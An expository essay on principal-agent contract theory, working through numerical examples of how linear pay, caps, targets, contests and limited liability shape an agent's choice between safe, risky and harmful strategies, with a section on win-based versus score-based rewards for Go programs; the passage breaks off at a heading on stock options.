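# Does Paying for Results Keep Agents Willing to Take Risky Strategies with Positive Expected Value?

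## The choice between a safe and a risky strategy, and two ways to pay for it

In economics, a principal pays for work, and an agent does the work and chooses how to do it. Examples are shareholders and a chief executive, a client and a lawyer, and a landowner and a sharecropper. The agent often has to choose between a safe strategy, which brings a modest and predictable result, and a risky strategy, which will probably fail but brings in more on average. The principal can pay for results and leave the method to the agent, or pay for working in a way that an evaluator considers sound, whatever the result. The question is when each kind of payment keeps agents willing to take the risky strategy.

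Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, a review for organisational researchers, separated two problems between a principal and an agent. The first arises when they want different things and the principal cannot easily check what the agent is doing. The second arises when they have different attitudes to risk, because they may then prefer different actions. Popular discussion of incentives focuses mostly on shirking, which is part of the first problem. But a difference in attitude to risk can lead even an honest, hard-working agent to choose the wrong strategy, and working harder at that strategy does not correct the choice.

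### Safe, Bold and Harmful

Suppose an agent has three strategies. The results go to the principal and are given in any unit of money, before subtracting the agent's pay.

| Strategy | Possible results | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 for certain | 10 | 0 |
| Bold | 50 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 15 | 525 |
| Harmful | 50 with probability 0.3, otherwise −30 | −6 | 1,344 |

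The expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For Bold it is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 0 = 15, and for Harmful it is 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 30 = −6. The variance measures how widely the results spread, and is their average squared distance from the expected value, again weighted by probability. Bold's result is 35 above its expected value with probability 0.3 and 15 below it with probability 0.7, so its variance is 0.3 × 35² + 0.7 × 15² = 525. All three strategies require the same effort from the agent unless stated otherwise, so the agent can't prefer one because it is less work.

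Bold fails seven times in ten, so a single attempt will usually do worse than Safe. Its advantage shows over many attempts. If a hundred agents each try Bold independently, they bring in 1,500 on average, while a hundred agents on Safe bring in a certain 1,000, and the Bold group comes out ahead with a probability of about 98 percent. This is roughly why economists usually assume that the principal ranks strategies by expected value alone. Eisenhardt reports the argument that agents should be more cautious than principals, because principals can spread their investments while agents cannot spread their employment. The assumption about principals is a simplification. It fails, for example, for the owner of a small firm whose survival depends on one project, because that owner cannot average over many attempts.

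The example includes Harmful because a principal who wants agents to choose by expected value doesn't simply want them to take more risk. Harmful succeeds as often as Bold and yields as much when it does. The two differ only in their failures, so someone who sees only the successes can't tell them apart. Harmful also has a lower expected value than doing nothing, which yields 0. The principal therefore wants agents to prefer Bold to Safe, Safe to doing nothing, and doing nothing to Harmful.

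### Attitudes to risk

A risk-neutral agent ranks gambles by expected value alone. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, and a risk-loving agent prefers the gamble. To put numbers on these attitudes, economists use a utility function, which assigns a value u(x) to each amount of money x. The expected utility of a gamble is then the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent picks the gamble for which this sum is highest. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and then spends most of its length on the challenges to it.)

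The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. An agent working without a principal keeps the whole result. If this agent's utility is the square root of the amount, Bold gives an expected utility of 0.3 × √50, or about 2.12. The sure amount with the same utility is 2.12², or 4.5, so the agent prefers Safe, which is worth 10, even though Bold brings in 50% more on average. For a risk-neutral agent, the certainty equivalent of Bold is its expected value, 15. For a risk-loving agent whose utility is the square of the amount, it is about 27.

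HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* connects these cases to the shape of the utility function. If each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, the curve bends downward and the person is risk-averse. A straight line means the person is risk-neutral, and an upward bend means they are risk-loving. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent, which for the cautious person above is 15 − 4.5 = 10.5. Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964) shows that for small gambles this premium is about half the variance multiplied by a measure of risk aversion, a coefficient that captures how sharply the utility curve bends. This formula is why variance matters, but the approximation is less accurate for a gamble as large as Bold, where the agent may end up with 50 or with nothing.

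The same person can be cautious over one range of money and adventurous over another. HET Website describes how Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used a utility curve with several bends to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. People can also be risk-averse for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coffee drinker who cannot tolerate more than one cup with another who would enjoy every cup equally but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between no cups and two. Standard expected utility theory can represent both only with a utility curve that flattens out, which some philosophers consider a defect. This mostly doesn't matter for the choice between Safe and Bold, because "risk-averse" in the sense above describes what the agent prefers, whatever the reason.

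An agent's attitude to risk applies to the agent's pay, which can be very different from the result. Under a fixed fee, Bold is not a gamble for the agent, so even the most timid person has nothing to lose or gain by trying it. Any pay scheme turns the principal's gamble into a different one for the agent, and the agent chooses based on that second gamble.

### Pay for the result and pay for the method

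Outcome-based pay depends only on the measured result, while method-based pay depends on an evaluator's judgement of what the agent did, whatever the result. In the management literature, Eisenhardt draws much the same distinction between outcome-oriented contracts, such as commissions and stock options, and behaviour-oriented ones, such as salaries under hierarchical supervision. TheoryHub, an online catalogue of academic theories, includes compliance with a process among the things a behaviour-based contract can reward. Real jobs often mix the two, for example by adding a bonus to a salary, but the pure forms are easier to reason about.

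*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents a formal model of outcome-based pay in which the principal cannot see the agent's action, only its outcome. A contract therefore specifies a payment for each possible outcome. The agent subtracts each action's cost from its expected payment and chooses the action that leaves the most.

In their worked example, the agent's choice depends on the exact payments in that list. The agent can do nothing at no cost, take a middling action at a cost of 1, or take a demanding one at a cost of 2, which give the principal expected rewards of 0, 4 and 6. The possible rewards are 0, 1 and 7, for which the first contract pays the agent 0, 1 and 3. After costs, the agent expects 1 from the middling action and only 2/3 from the demanding one, so the agent takes the middling action and the principal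 expects to keep 2. The second contract pays 0, 0 and 3. The two actions then leave the agent equally well off, and on the usual assumption that the agent settles ties in the principal's favour, the agent takes the demanding action and the principal expects to keep 3.5. Both contracts pay purely for results, and both parties are risk-neutral, so a claim that paying for results leads to good choices needs to specify the payments.

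Method-based pay assumes that the evaluator can observe the agent's action. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) formalizes this by letting the principal inspect the action at a cost. The evaluator must also judge whether the action was a good choice, which can be a problem for a strategy like Bold.

Bold beats Safe on average if its chance of success is above 0.2, since 0.2 × 50 = 10. The true chance is 0.3. An honest evaluator who has never seen such a strategy work may put the chance at 0.1, correctly calculate an expected value of 5, and mark the agent down for choosing it. An agent who foresees this will choose Safe, however sure they are about Bold. An evaluator who judges only results can count what came in without estimating Bold's chances or even knowing what the strategy was.

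Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, gives an example of a principal who pays for results because it lacks this sort of knowledge. A construction company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions there, monitors its project manager, and pays a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it leaves the decisions there to the manager and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit. Prendergast's point is about a headquarters that does not know what to ask for. It can be extended to a headquarters that turns down good ideas because they look unsound, since a company that insisted on grading its manager's methods in Armenia would have only its Canadian experience to judge them by.

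Paying by result also has two drawbacks. First, somebody has to measure the result, and Prendergast notes that a manager can doctor the accounts to make a failing project look healthy. Second, results depend partly on luck, and Eisenhardt describes outcome-based contracts as motivating agents but also shifting risk onto them. Paying by result spares the principal from having to understand Bold, but it can also expose the agent to Bold's seven failures in ten, and a cautious agent may avoid Bold for that reason.

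### Three meanings of "preserving the incentive"

When people argue that a pay scheme preserves the incentive to take good risks, they can have three different things in mind:

- **Shared ranking:** the agent ranks the strategies as the principal does, with Bold above Safe.
- **Willingness to start:** the agent expects enough from the job to take it on and make the effort.
- **No pull towards bad gambles:** the scheme does not make a strategy like Harmful attractive.

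Malcomson (2010), in *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?*, separates similar conditions in a formal model. A manager first accepts or declines a contract, then decides whether to put effort into learning about the available options, and then picks one. The contract has to satisfy a separate condition at each stage. The first two conditions concern willingness to start, and the third, that the manager picks the option the principal would have picked, concerns shared ranking.

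A numerical example shows how the three differ. Suppose the agent is risk-neutral and each strategy takes effort worth 2. We can then compare the agent's expected pay under three simple schemes.

| Scheme | Safe | Bold | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the result, with losses charged at the same rate | 1 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| A fee of 3 for any attempt | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A bonus of 10 for a result of 50, otherwise nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |

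An agent paid a tenth of the result ranks the strategies exactly as the principal does, but it chooses not to work, because even Bold pays too little to make up for the effort. The flat fee gets the agent to work but gives it no reason to prefer one strategy over another. The bonus works when the only choices are Safe and Bold, since the agent prefers Bold and the pay makes up for the effort. But because the agent bears none of the loss of 30, Harmful is worth as much to it as Bold and far more than Safe, so it picks Harmful when Bold is unavailable.

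An agent who shared the principal's ranking of every option, including idleness, would never choose Harmful. Bad gambles are still worth listing separately because arguments and experiments usually compare only a few options, often just one safe and one risky. An agent who chooses Bold over Safe may be going by expected value, but may also simply like long shots or have pay that hides the losses. Offering Harmful as well distinguishes the first case from the other two.

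Pay schemes can also lead agents to take too much risk or too little. Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, analysed an executive who must work to learn how profitable various projects are and then select one. He found conditions under which the executive takes on too few risky projects from the principal's point of view, and others under which he takes on too many. Malcomson likewise found that a manager whose pay has a floor may be more or less cautious than the principal would be with the same information. If a company's managers start more risky projects after it changes its pay scheme, the company has therefore learned little until it finds out whether the new projects resemble Bold or Harmful.

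## Pay in proportion to results, and what caps, targets and contests change

Paying a risk-neutral agent a constant share of the result is the most direct way to get the agent to rank strategies as the principal does. Under this linear pay, an agent whose work brings in x receives f + s·x, where f is a fixed amount and s is the share. Losses reduce pay at the same rate that gains increase it.

### Why a constant share preserves the ranking

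Let X and Y be the uncertain results of two strategies that take the same effort. Multiplying every possible result by s multiplies the average by s, and adding f to every result adds f to the average. The expected pay from the first strategy is therefore f + s·E[X], where E[X] is its expected value, and the expected pay from the second is f + s·E[Y]. The difference between them is

s · (E[X] − E[Y]).

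The fixed amount and the cost of effort cancel. As long as s is positive, the difference has the same sign as E[X] − E[Y], so a risk-neutral agent prefers the strategy with the higher expected value, regardless of variance. The principal keeps (1 − s)·x − f, which is also linear in x, so for any share below 100%, paying the agent doesn't change how the principal ranks the strategies.

An agent paid a 1% share ranks Bold and Safe the same way as one paid 90%, but has less at stake. At 1%, choosing Bold over Safe is worth only 0.05 to the agent. The ranking also depends on the agent's estimate of Bold's chances, which may be mistaken.

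Other pay schemes can get particular choices right, but none gets every choice right. This follows from Jensen's inequality. If pay rises more and more slowly as results improve, a gamble pays less on average than getting its average result for certain, and if pay rises faster and faster, the gamble pays more.

With a commission of 20% on the first 20 units and 5% on anything beyond, Safe pays 2. Bold pays 5.5 when it succeeds, or 1.65 on average, so the agent chooses Safe. If the two rates are swapped, Safe pays 0.5 and Bold pays 2.1 on average, so the agent correctly prefers Bold. But the agent would also prefer a long shot with a one-in-ten chance of bringing in 50 to Safe, because the long shot pays 0.7 on average, even though its expected value is only 5.

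The general proof needs only one place where the pay curve departs from a straight line. There is then a gamble, with probability p of a high result H and otherwise a low result L, whose expected pay differs from the pay for its average result, m = p·H + (1 − p)·L. If the pay for m is higher, the agent prefers m for certain to the gamble, although both bring in m on average. A very slight increase in the probability of H raises the gamble's average result above m but barely changes its expected pay, so the agent still prefers m for certain, while the principal prefers the gamble. If the pay for m is lower, a very slight decrease in the probability of H leaves the agent preferring a gamble whose average result is now below m.

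This proves that a reversal exists for some pair of strategies, but the agent may never face that pair. A principal who knows exactly what the agent can do may therefore be safe with a curved scheme. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, describe a 1998 result by Peter Diamond. As the cost of effort shrinks relative to the sums at stake, the best contract approaches a linear one, but only if the agent has enough ways of reshaping the distribution of results.

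### When the agent bears the cost of the effort

The proof assumed that strategies take equal effort. When they don't, the agent's share affects which projects are worth attempting, because the agent usually supplies all the effort and receives only part of the result. If a project takes effort worth c and brings in E on average, the two parties together gain whenever E exceeds c, but an agent with share s gains only when s·E exceeds c. With a share of a fifth, the agent skips every project that brings in, on average, less than five times the value of the effort. Raising the fixed amount doesn't help, because an agent who accepts the job collects it even after doing nothing.

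Unequal effort also distorts the choice between strategies. Suppose Safe takes effort worth 2 and Bold, which is unfamiliar, takes effort worth 5. After subtracting effort, Safe is worth 8 to the two parties together and Bold 10. Switching to Bold raises the agent's expected pay by 5 times the agent's share but takes 3 more effort, so the agent switches only if the share is at least 60%. The principal would then keep 6 on average. At a 20% share, the agent is just willing to work on Safe, and the principal keeps 8. A principal who can offer only a constant share will therefore choose one that leads to Safe, even knowing that Bold is the better project.

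The classic remedy is to sell the agent the whole result for an upfront fee. In the formula, s is 1 and f is negative. If the fee is 10, an agent who chooses Bold expects 15 − 5 − 10 = 0, and one who chooses Safe expects 10 − 2 − 10 = −2. If the fee is just below 10, the agent accepts and chooses Bold, and the principal gets nearly all of the project's value. The agent makes the right choice whatever the strategies are, because the agent bears every cost and receives every benefit.

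Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, call this solution simple but unsatisfying, since a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner. The agent has to pay 10 in advance and gets nothing back seven times out of ten. Few employees have that much cash, and a loan repaid only after a success would put the losses on the lender and leave the agent gambling with someone else's money. Palomino and Prat make the same point about fund managers. An investor would ideally sell the portfolio's return to the manager for its expected value, but cannot if the manager can refuse negative pay.

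An agent with some savings can buy part of the result. In the example, 60% of the result for a fee of 4 is enough to make Bold acceptable, and the principal again ends up with 10 on average: the fee plus 40% of 15. (A risk-averse agent would want a discount on either deal.)

If the agent has no savings, the principal can do better than with a constant share. A bonus of 16.7 for a result of 50, and nothing otherwise, pays the agent an average of 5 for Bold, which just covers the effort, and nothing for Safe. The principal keeps 10, as much as the sale would have brought in. Dütting and colleagues give a simpler case without risk. An agent can produce 1 at no cost, or 3 at a cost of 4/3. Paying 4/3 for a result of 3 leaves the principal with 5/3. With a constant share, the agent produces 3 only if the share is at least two thirds, so the principal never keeps more than 1.

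A linear contract pays the agent a constant share of the results. Dütting and colleagues proved that with n possible actions, the best contract brings the principal at most n times as much as the best linear one, and that some cases reach this limit. They conclude that linear pay is far from optimal only when there are many actions and both their costs and their expected rewards vary enormously. Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2022) add in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* that these bad cases depend on the principal knowing the agent's cost of effort. When the principal is uncertain enough about that cost, linear pay is close to optimal.

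### A principal who does not know all the agent's options

The bonus of 16.7 was tailored to two known strategies. Suppose the agent also knows a third method, which takes no effort and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in 50. The bonus makes this method worth 1.67 to the agent, while Bold is worth nothing after effort. The agent therefore chooses the third method, and the principal keeps 3.33 on average instead of 10. The 20% share does only slightly better. It makes the third method worth 1 to the agent and Safe worth nothing after effort, so the agent again chooses the third method, and the principal keeps 4 on average.

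Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asked what a principal should offer when the agent may have options like this. In his model both parties are risk-neutral, the worst possible result is 0, and pay can never fall below 0. The principal knows the costs and the chances of each result for some of the agent's possible actions. The agent may also have any number of other actions, and the principal does not know what they are or how likely they are to exist. The principal therefore judges each contract by its worst case, the lowest expected profit over every possible set of actions that includes the known ones.

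In this setting, giving the agent a constant share s of output guarantees the principal a profit. The agent can always take the best known action, which has an expected payoff of V after effort, so any action they choose instead must be at least as attractive. The agent's expected pay is therefore at least V whatever they choose. The principal receives (1 − s)/s for every unit the agent receives, and so expects at least V·(1 − s)/s. In Carroll's illustration, the agent receives a third of the output and has a known action worth 400 to them. The principal receives two units for each of the agent's, and so expects at least 800.

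The formula, applied to Safe and Bold with efforts of 2 and 5, shows why the 20% share did so badly. The agent's best payoff from a known method was 0 at that share, so the principal's guarantee was 0 too. The guarantee is highest at a share of about 45%, where Safe is worth 2.47 to the agent and the principal can count on 3.06. The lazy long shot is worth only 2.24 to the agent at that share, so the agent stays with Safe and the principal keeps 5.5. The worst case would be an effortless method that brings in about 5.5 on average, which is just enough for the agent to choose it over Safe.

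Carroll's main result is that no other contract guarantees the principal more profit than the best linear one. His proof starts with an arbitrary contract, drawn as a curve of pay against results. Each action the agent might take is a point showing its expected result and expected pay, and all these points lie in the region formed by joining points on the curve with straight lines. The agent will only choose points where expected pay is at least the payoff from the best known action. Among these, the point where the principal's profit is lowest lies on the region's edge.

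The next step is to draw the straight line that touches the region at that worst point and use it as the new contract. This contract pays at least as much as the original curve for every result, so the agent's fallback is at least as good as before. Because the line is straight, it ties the principal's profit to the agent's pay at a fixed rate, so the profit cannot fall below its old worst level. The principal can then remove any fixed payment from the new contract, since it costs money without affecting the agent's choice.

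The guarantee sets a minimum for the principal's profit but does not ensure that the agent takes good risks. At the 45% share, Bold is worth 1.71 to the agent and Safe is worth 2.47, so the agent chooses Safe under the contract that is best by Carroll's standard. If both strategies took effort worth 2, the best share would be about 37% and the guarantee would be about 6. The agent would then choose Bold because the efforts are equal, as the proof about rankings requires.

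The optimality result also holds only among contracts that the principal fixes in advance. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that a principal who believes randomising protects against the unknown can get a strictly better guarantee by choosing at random between several linear contracts. This is true whenever the best single linear contract gives the agent a positive share.

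Dütting and colleagues proved a related theorem closer to the problem of judging a strategy like Bold. The principal knows every action, its cost and its expected reward, but not how the rewards vary around that average. A linear contract again maximises the worst-case profit. A principal who knew the full distributions could do better, but sometimes only with a very odd contract. In one of their examples, the best contract pays the agent 3.93 for a result of 5 and nothing for a result of 5.2, so a salesperson who reached 5.2 would gain by hiding or cancelling orders.

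### Caps and targets

A cap on pay is a common departure from linearity. Suppose the agent receives a constant share s of results, but only up to a cap K. If K is between 10 and 50, Safe still pays 10·s, while Bold pays 0.3·K·s on average. These are equal when K is 33.3, and below that the agent earns more from Safe. The cap lowers the agent's pay only when Bold succeeds, so it removes part of the compensation for the seven failures in ten. If success is rarer, the cap has to be higher to keep the risky strategy worthwhile for the agent. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 5,000 has an expected value of 50, five times that of Safe, but under a cap of 500 it pays on average only half as much as Safe.

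A bonus for reaching a target depends only on whether the agent reaches it, so the agent's best strategy is the one most likely to do so. With a target of 10, Safe earns the bonus for certain and Bold earns it three times in ten, so the agent chooses Safe. If the target is 40, Safe never earns the bonus and the agent chooses Bold, although neither strategy's expected value has changed. A high target can also lead the agent to choose the worse of two risky strategies. An agent who needs 40 would prefer a 35% chance of exactly 40 to Bold's 30% chance of 50, even though the first has an expected value of 14, which is lower than Bold's.

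A principal who knows the options can try to set the target to encourage the right amount of risk. Palomino and Prat study this for a fund manager who decides how hard to research investments and how risky a portfolio to hold. In their model, the expected return is highest at one level of risk and falls on either side of it. The investor sees only the final return. They find that, under general conditions, one of the best contracts pays a fixed bonus if the return exceeds a threshold, and that a higher threshold leads the manager to take more risk.

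If a manager who does no research can hold only riskless assets, a well-placed bonus threshold leads the manager to do the research and take the right amount of risk. If a lazy manager can also gamble, they can win the bonus by luck, so it has to be larger to make research worthwhile. That gives the investor a reason to move the threshold away from that point. Raising it cuts the lazy manager's chances of winning by proportionately more than the diligent one's. Lowering it makes both managers take less risk, which makes it easier for the investor to tell them apart by their returns.

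Palomino and Prat work out which of these effects dominates in the limiting case where effort matters very little. If the expected return falls steeply as risk moves away from its best level, the investor sets a high threshold and the manager takes too much risk. If it falls only gently, as it may for a manager with access to sophisticated financial instruments, the threshold is low and the manager is too cautious. In both cases, even an investor who perfectly understands the manager's options chooses a bonus that produces the wrong amount of risk, because correcting it would cost more in pay.

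Targets also make the agent's choice depend on results so far. An agent with a yearly target of 40 who has brought in 35 will choose Safe for the last project, since another 10 is enough. A colleague who has brought in 20 will choose Bold, and one who has already reached 45 has no reason to prefer either. Linear pay gives all three the same reason to choose Bold. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust contracting with additive noise*, study a similar property for effort. Their agent sees a random shock to output before deciding how hard to work, and linear pay gives the same incentive whether the shock was good or bad.

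### Contests

In a contest, the target is whatever the other contestants achieve. Suppose the best result among n contestants wins a single prize, and ties split it evenly. If everyone else plays Safe, an entrant who also plays Safe gets 1/n of the prize on average, while one who plays Bold wins outright with probability 0.3. Bold is therefore the worse choice with two or three contestants and the better choice with four or more. The table also covers the case where all the others play Bold, in which a Safe entrant wins only if they all fail.

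| Contestants | Others all Safe: play Safe | Others all Safe: play Bold | Others all Bold: play Safe | Others all Bold: play Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 30% | 49% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% | 34.3% | 25% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 30% | 16.8% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 30% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 4% | 10% |

The percentages are average shares of the prize. With two or three contestants, if everyone plays Safe, nobody gains by switching to Bold. With seven or more, if everyone plays Bold, nobody gains by switching to Safe. With four to six, a contestant does better by playing the other strategy when everyone else plays the same one, so some mixture of the two is likely.

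A large contest therefore encourages Bold, but it would also encourage much worse gambles. Against nine rivals who play Safe, a method with an 11% chance of bringing in 11, and nothing otherwise, is a slightly better entry than Safe, even though its expected value is only 1.21. A contest in which the worst performer loses their job discourages Bold. Someone whose nine colleagues all play Safe has a one-in-ten chance of dismissal if they also play Safe, and a seven-in-ten chance if they play Bold.

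Contestants who can see the scores will also take more or less risk depending on their position. Suppose one round remains and a contestant's only rival will play Safe. A contestant who leads by 5 is certain to win with Safe but wins only three times in ten with Bold. One who trails by 5 cannot win with Safe. Chalkdust, a mathematics magazine, analyses a coin game in which every flip has an expected value of zero, which isolates the effect of position. A player far enough ahead should stop flipping, and a player behind should gamble heavily. The best strategy often leads to a narrow win or a heavy loss, while the average score stays at zero.

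Fund managers are in a similar position if investors move their money to the year's best performers, since a manager who is behind at midyear still has six months to catch up. Palomino and Prat cite Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and Chevalier and Ellison (1997) as empirical studies of how managers adjust risk in response to incentives.

### Winning and scoring in Go

Researchers could reward Go programs for scoring instead of winning. In Go, two players compete for territory, and the difference in points determines the winner. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors learned from a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, however large the margin. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, explain that such programs make inferior moves late in the game because every winning final position earns the same reward. *SAI* (2019), which introduces a Go program of that name,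 notes the same problem in positions that are nearly lost. When the chance of winning is close to 0 or 1, it hardly changes from one move to the next, so the program cannot use it to tell a good move from a bad one.

*SAI* models the chance of winning as an S-shaped function of points. In simplified form, a player leading by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β·d)), where β measures how much each point matters. This curve bends upward when the player is behind and downward when the player is ahead. By Jensen's inequality, a program that maximises its chance of winning should increase the variance of the score when it is losing and reduce it when it is winning.

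With β at 0.5, for example, a player who is 5 points behind wins 7.6% of the time. A gamble that gains or loses 5 points with equal probability leaves the expected score unchanged but raises the chance of winning to about 25%. For a player who is 5 points ahead, the same gamble lowers the chance of winning from 92.4% to about 75%. A program rewarded in proportion to its score would be indifferent to the gamble in both positions.

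Pasqualini and colleagues trained a version of an open-source program with the point difference as the reward instead, over 1.4 million games against itself on a nine-by-nine board. It became a coherent player but stopped improving early. It lost 14 of 15 games against a strong amateur, despite holding a clear advantage in several of them. In balanced positions it sometimes tried to increase its lead instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost because of it. It won 48% of its games against a medium-strength version of SAI and 15.5% against a stronger one.

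These losses partly reflect what each program was trained to maximise. A program that maximises points will accept a lower chance of winning in return for a bigger average margin, and the matches counted only wins. The proof about linear pay has the same limitation, because the agent ranks strategies by whatever result the principal measures. If the principal needs to win, as a firm bidding for a single contract does, paying for the margin encourages the wrong risks. But Pasqualini and colleagues also mention a problem unrelated to risk, which is that training on the score may be unstable because a single point can change the winner. One training run on a small board cannot separate the two explanations.

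### An argument for thresholds in investment screening

Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, defend thresholds for a different kind of job. In their model, a junior employee of an investment firm researches a company and advises the firm to invest or pass. More accurate research takes more effort. The firm later learns how the company did even if it passed, for instance because a competitor invested. Keppo and Li show that one of the best contracts pays a single bonus if the employee advised investing and the return was very high, or advised passing and the return was very low. This result holds if good and bad prospects are equally likely and mirror each other, and higher returns are stronger evidence of a good prospect.

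Paying in the second case, for correct caution, removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the firm paid only for successful investments, an employee who had found bad news would still recommend investing and hope to be lucky.

Their numerical example compares the bonus with a constant share. A safe investment returns 1. The risky company returns 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 if it is good and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 if it is bad. With the best constant share, one twelfth, the employee does enough research to be right 75% of the time, and the firm keeps 1.008 on average. With the best threshold contract, which pays a bonus of one sixth, the employee is always right and the firm keeps 1.1, about 9% more. Keppo and Li also prove that in their model the best contract never brings in more than twice as much as the best linear one.

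Most of the difference comes from the rule that pay can't be negative. The employee earns 0.083 from the safe investment without any research, and pay under the constant share averages only 0.092, so almost all of it rewards a return that the firm could have had anyway. If the firm could pay the employee a sixth of any return above 1 and charge them a sixth of any shortfall, the employee would again research until they were certain. The average pay would be 0.033, twice the cost of the research, and the firm would keep 1.167. In this example, linear pay with shared losses does better than the threshold.

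The employee in this model also has no control over how risky the company is. They can change how accurate their advice is, and the bonus for extreme returns rewards accuracy because those returns show most clearly whether the advice was right. By contrast, Palomino and Prat's fund manager can choose a riskier portfolio to reach the threshold, and an agent choosing between Safe and Bold can likewise choose the riskier option.

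## When losses are not charged to the agent

Linear pay leads a risk-neutral agent to rank strategies correctly only if losses reduce pay as steeply as gains increase it. Most agents couldn't cover a large loss, and most contracts don't require them to. An employee who loses the firm a million may be fired but usually doesn't have to repay the money. Economists call this kind of floor on pay "limited liability."

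Suppose the agent receives a tenth of any gain and nothing after a loss. Safe still pays 1 and Bold 1.5 on average. Harmful pays 5 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, so it also averages 1.5. It averaged −0.6 when the agent shared the losses. The agent still has a reason to choose Bold over Safe, but now has an equally strong reason to choose Harmful over Safe. Harmful would still pay the agent 1.5 on average if each failure cost the principal 3,000 instead of 30.

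### Why a floor rewards spread

On a graph of pay against results, this scheme is flat at zero for all losses and rises by 0.1 for each unit of gain. This curve is convex, so by Jensen's inequality a gamble that could end in either a loss or a gain has higher expected pay than the agent would get for its average result with certainty. Harmful's expected pay lies on a straight line from −30, where pay is 0, to 50, where pay is 5. At Harmful's average result of −6, that line gives expected pay of 1.5, while a certain result of −6 would pay 0. The agent gains the extra 1.5 because the results are spread out.

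An agent who keeps a share of gains but isn't charged for losses can raise its expected pay by taking more risk, even if the expected result stays the same. Suppose the agent's share is 10%. A certain result of 10 pays 1. If the agent adds a coin flip that wins or loses 50, the result is either 60 or −40. The average is still 10, but expected pay rises to 3. With a coin flip for 100, expected pay rises to 5.5.

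The floor amounts to linear pay plus free insurance against the agent's share of any loss. This insurance is worth nothing to an agent who chooses Safe or Bold, because neither can lose money. For Harmful it is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which raises the agent's expected pay from −0.6 to 1.5. A floor at zero does no damage when no available strategy can produce a loss, as in Carroll's model. When losses are possible, it can also distort the choice between two worthwhile gambles. A strategy that brings in 60 three times in ten and otherwise loses 10 has an expected value of 11, less than Bold's 15, but it pays the agent 1.8 on average, more than Bold's 1.5.

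### An agent who can add risk at no cost

In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) asked what contract a principal should offer an agent who can freely add risk to a result without changing its average. In the model, the agent works, sees a provisional result, and can then gamble with it before the principal measures the final one. Barron and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who expects to miss an earnings target and cuts maintenance to reach it, at the risk of a large loss later.

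Suppose final results can range from −30 to 50, and the agent again receives a tenth of gains and pays nothing for losses. With a provisional result of 10, the agent could accept pay of 1. But a coin flip between 50 and −30 also averages 10, and it pays 2.5 on average. In general, if w is the pay for a final result, the agent can turn a provisional result x into expected pay of

W(x) = the highest value of (1 − p)·w(L) + p·w(H), where (1 − p)·L + p·H = x.

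L and H are the low and high results of the gamble, and p is the probability of the high one. The curve W, the concave envelope of the contract, follows the pay curve where gambling doesn't help and replaces the rest with straight lines. In this example, W is a single line from a pay of 0 at x = −30 to a pay of 5 at x = 50, so the agent's expected pay is (x + 30)/16.

The principal could instead offer the envelope itself as the contract, here a fixed payment of 1.875 plus a sixteenth of the result. For each provisional result, the agent would expect the same pay as before, and so would work just as hard, but would no longer gain by gambling. A risk-neutral principal would be no worse off, and a risk-averse one would be better off. The principal can therefore ignore every contract whose pay curve bends upward.

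The remaining case is pay curves that bend downward. For any such curve, there is a straight line that starts at the same pay for the worst result and leaves the agent equally well off overall. The line lies below the curve for low results and above it for high ones. Harder work makes high results more likely, so moving pay towards them strengthens the incentive to work. The extra work raises the combined payoff while the agent's payoff stays the same, so the principal gains. If the line is so steep that the agent would do more work than it is worth, a flatter line is better still. Linear pay is therefore optimal for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability.

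The agent's ability to gamble rules out the contract the principal would otherwise prefer, a convex one that pays only for the very highest results. These results are the strongest evidence of effort, so paying only for them would otherwise be the cheapest way to motivate an agent whom the principal cannot fine.

In the example, the straight line gives expected pay of 2.81 for Bold, 2.5 for Safe, 1.875 for doing nothing and 1.5 for Harmful. The principal ranks the four options in the same order, and pay never falls below zero. However, the principal must pay even an idle agent 1.875. Keeping the agent's share at a tenth would require a fixed payment of 3, a tenth of the worst loss. If the worst loss were 300, the fixed payment would be 30, twice what Bold brings in on average. Barron and colleagues find that as the worst possible result gets lower, motivating the agent becomes so expensive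 that the best contract induces almost no effort.

The result also depends on gambling having no cost to the agent. When adding variance is costly, the best contract is slightly convex (it bends upward), but not enough to make gambling worthwhile. It approaches a straight line as the cost falls to zero. Barron and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies to salespeople who can move sales between periods. Under a convex contract, salespeople bunch their sales together to reach the steep part of the pay curve.

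### Stock options and chief executives

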